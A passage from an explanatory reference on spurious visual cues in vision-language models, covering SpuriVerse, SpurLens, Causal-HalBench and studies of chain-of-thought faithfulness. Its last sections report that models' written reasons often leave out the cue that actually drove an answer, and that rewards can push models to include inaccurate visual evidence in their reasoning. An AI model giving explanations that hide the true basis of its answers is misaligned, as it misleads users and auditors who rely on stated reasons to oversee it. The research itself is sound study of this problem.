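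For users not included in training, the demonstrations raised task success from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks completed for all ten users fell slightly, from 22.5% to 20.0%. The comparisons between users then raised these figures to 64.5% and 27.5%. Training with eight users instead of one added about 9 points, which suggests that variety contributed to the gain, not just additional training. The apps and types of task were the same in training and testing, so these results don't show whether the model would work in an unfamiliar app.

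### SpuriVerse, a test built from a model's mistakes

Photographs pose the same problem without any clicking. A person with an open umbrella usually means rain, but people also use umbrellas in the sun. Yang, Lee and colleagues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for such cues by starting from the mistakes of a well-known model:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing tests. It got 11,225 wrong.
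2. GPT-4o itself then judged which of these errors came from a spurious correlation and suggested the cue. This left 1,717 questions, of which human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of scenes with the same right answer, one with the cue and one without. For the umbrella, both scenes are sunny.
4. An image generator drew ten pictures from each description.
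5. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the cue.

This left 124 kinds of spurious correlation. Each has its original question and ten generated pictures with the cue, for 1,364 questions in total. In 37% of the kinds, the model attended to the most prominent thing in the picture, for example a person jumping in the middle when the question was about someone sitting in the corner. That may be a failure to find the right person more than reliance on a correlation.

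In 2025, the best of 15 models answered 35.0% of the original questions correctly, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The models included o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the score is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

The below-chance scores are partly due to how the questions were selected. GPT-4o had already got the original questions wrong, so it was bound to do badly on them again (17.3%), and models trained on similar material tend to make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test. Models scored between 24% and 50% on them, compared with 68% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources, but this still compares generated pictures with real ones. The cleanest estimate would come from comparing the paired pictures with and without the cue, using models that played no part in choosing the questions.

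### Warnings and retraining

Asking the models to reason step by step helped little on the original questions. GPT-4o improved from 16% to 25%, but Qwen2.5-VL did not improve and Llama 3.2 got slightly worse. All three did better when told to describe possible spurious features first and then answer without relying on them, scoring between 42% and 52%. Their accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than 2 points, so this instruction did not simply make them reject every obvious answer.

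Yang and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-VL on some kinds of spurious correlation and tested it on others.

| Training material | Original questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original questions | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with a cue | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

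The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of considering the whole scene. The rise to 78.4% is striking because the test contained only kinds of cue that were absent from the retraining. However, the cue suggests the wrong answer in all the generated pictures, so a model could score well by using a new shortcut, rejecting whichever answer first seems right. The 14-point fall on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues instead take the fall as a sign that models normally need shortcuts to score well. Pictures of umbrellas in real rain would help to show whether the model had learned to look at the sky or only to distrust umbrellas, since in the second case it would get them wrong.

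### Cues that make a model report absent objects

SpuriVerse depends on errors that someone has already collected. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What's Not There*, introduced SpurLens, which searches for cues automatically:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear in pictures of a chosen object. For a fire hydrant, these might include a road or a pavement. Follow-up questions remove anything that is part of the object or almost never appears without it.
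2. An object detector scores how clearly each of these things appears in a large set of pictures, none of which contains the chosen object.
3. For each candidate cue, the software takes the 50 or 100 pictures with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
4. The model under test has to say whether the object is present. It receives three differently worded questions about each picture.
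5. The cue with the largest difference in false "yes" answers between the two sets is the strongest one for that object.

```
gap = P( "yes" | object absent, cue present ) − P( "yes" | object absent, cue absent )
```

The same procedure, applied to pictures that contain the object, measures how often a model misses the object when the cue is absent. The table gives the average rate of false reports for the strongest cues in two collections of photographs.

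| Model | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without cue | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 18.8% | 1.4% | 20.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 11.1% | 0.6% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 8.3% | 0.6% | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.6% | 0.3% | 9.8% | 1.1% |

A bird feeder made LLaVA report birds that were not there. The models also missed more objects when such a cue was absent. GPT-4o-mini recognised 87.6% of the objects in COCO pictures with the strongest cue and 69.7% in pictures without it.

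Choosing the largest of many differences inflates the result, because some cues will look strong by chance. Hosseini and colleagues checked this by ranking the pictures at random several times and keeping the largest difference, which was consistently smaller than the one SpurLens found. They also left out three kinds of object because of the risk of labelling errors, since a "false" report of a keyboard may be correct if nobody labelled the keyboard. They did not edit the pictures, though, so those with a feeder may differ in other ways too, such as showing more gardens.

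Changing the question reduced some errors but increased others. When Qwen2-VL had to describe the picture before answering, false reports of an object when its usual cue was present fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, but the model recognised only 82.3% of the objects that appeared without their usual cue, down from 91.9%. Telling it to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds raised false reports to 16.4%.

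To locate the problem, Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers for the language part to use. These classifiers depended on the cues about as much as Qwen2-VL did, with a gap of roughly 6 points. The researchers conclude that the encoder is largely responsible and the language part is not. This doesn't quite follow, because a new classifier can learn the correlation from its own training pictures, as happens with the classifiers that test for concepts. The result shows that the cue is available in the encoder's output, but not whether the language part independently contributes to the model's reliance on it.

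### Replacing a skier with a bear

Editing the cue gives stronger evidence than sorting photographs. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced one object in each of 757 photographs with something that rarely appears in such a scene. In one picture, a bear replaced the skier. The skis remained, so a model that recognised skis by their appearance should still have reported them.

All nine models recognised fewer of the unchanged objects after the edit. The drop ranged from 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL to 8.1 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell from 81.9% to 73.8%. The researchers also asked about absent objects that often accompany the removed one, such as a snowboard when the skier was removed. The models were less likely to report these objects after the edit. The improvement was 10.2 points for Kimi-VL but 1.5 points or less for six of the nine models.

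These effects are smaller than the largest gaps found with SpurLens, partly because Xu and colleagues did not search for the strongest cue for each object. The edits may have damaged the skis or left odd edges around them, although the researchers discarded poor pictures by hand. Using the same editor to replace the skier with a different skier would show how much of the drop came from editing alone.

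### Reasons that leave out the cue

In all these tests, researchers found the cue by changing or sorting pictures. They can also ask a vision-language model why it gave an answer, and many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the models mentioned cues such as the bird feeder, researchers could find them without SpurLens.

The errors that SpurLens uncovered suggest that models' explanations often don't mention the context that misled them. GPT-4o-mini wrongly identified a bird as "likely a ruffed grouse" and added that such birds typically have a rounded body and a short tail. This apparent reason describes grouse in general and doesn't mention the surroundings. Some of the clicking errors show a similar mismatch between what a model says and what it does. One model correctly described a "Notifications" option as being between two other menu items, then clicked somewhere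 else.

In systematic tests, researchers add a cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. Only answers that the cue changed should count. If a cue changes 30 of 100 answers and the model mentions it in 6 of those 30, the acknowledgement rate is 20%. Including the other 70 would be misleading, because a model that ignored the cue is right not to give it as a reason.

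Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared cues in a question's text with cues in the picture and sorted the models' reasoning by how it dealt with them. Even models built for reasoning mentioned subtle visual cues much less often than explicit textual ones.

The comparison changes both the medium and the subtlety of the cues, since the textual cues were explicit and the visual ones subtle. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that reasoning models given only text struggle to mention cues that the text does not state openly. Subtlety may therefore matter as much as the difference between words and pictures. A researcher could separate the two effects by printing the same hint in the question for one group of trials and inside the picture for another. The distinction matters little in practice for most of the cues in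 this reference, because menu styles, tints and backgrounds are both visual and unstated.

Training also seems to affect how often models mention such cues. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) describes a finding that models trained by reinforcement learning mention them more often, and a hypothesis that models mention a cue if it seems a reasonable basis for an answer. If so, stated reasoning is least informative about the cues that matter most here, those that seem unreasonable. For example, a model might say that it identified a teacher from the classroom, but not that it rejected an application because of the typeface.

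Reasoning that refers to the picture may still not be what produced the answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examines models whose written reasoning includes visual information from the picture. Corrupting this visual information hardly changed the answers, while altering the text part of the reasoning changed them considerably. The visual information was often inaccurate even when the answer was right. The researchers blame the reward used in training, which encouraged models to include visual information whether or not it was correct. A reader therefore can't treat the visual evidence in the reasoning as the basis for the answer, although the models may still have used the original picture directly.

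An explanation that leaves out the cue is worse for interpretability than the one about menu style, which at least let an engineer predict the effect of a software update. A fluent explanation based on the applicant's income would satisfy more readers but be less useful for prediction. Form content and menu style mostly point to the same decision, so a reader who checked the income explanation against past decisions would usually find that they agreed, but would not expect the run of rejections after the update.

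Balasubramanian and colleagues found that many models sometimes reason correctly towards one answer and then abruptly give another, which they call inconsistent reasoning. A reader who notices the switch has reason to suspect a hidden cue but cannot tell which one. Consistent reasoning gives no such warning, and an auditor who tests a model only with explicit textual cues could trust it too much. To check a stated reason, the auditor would have to edit the picture so that the reason no longer holds and see whether the answer changes.
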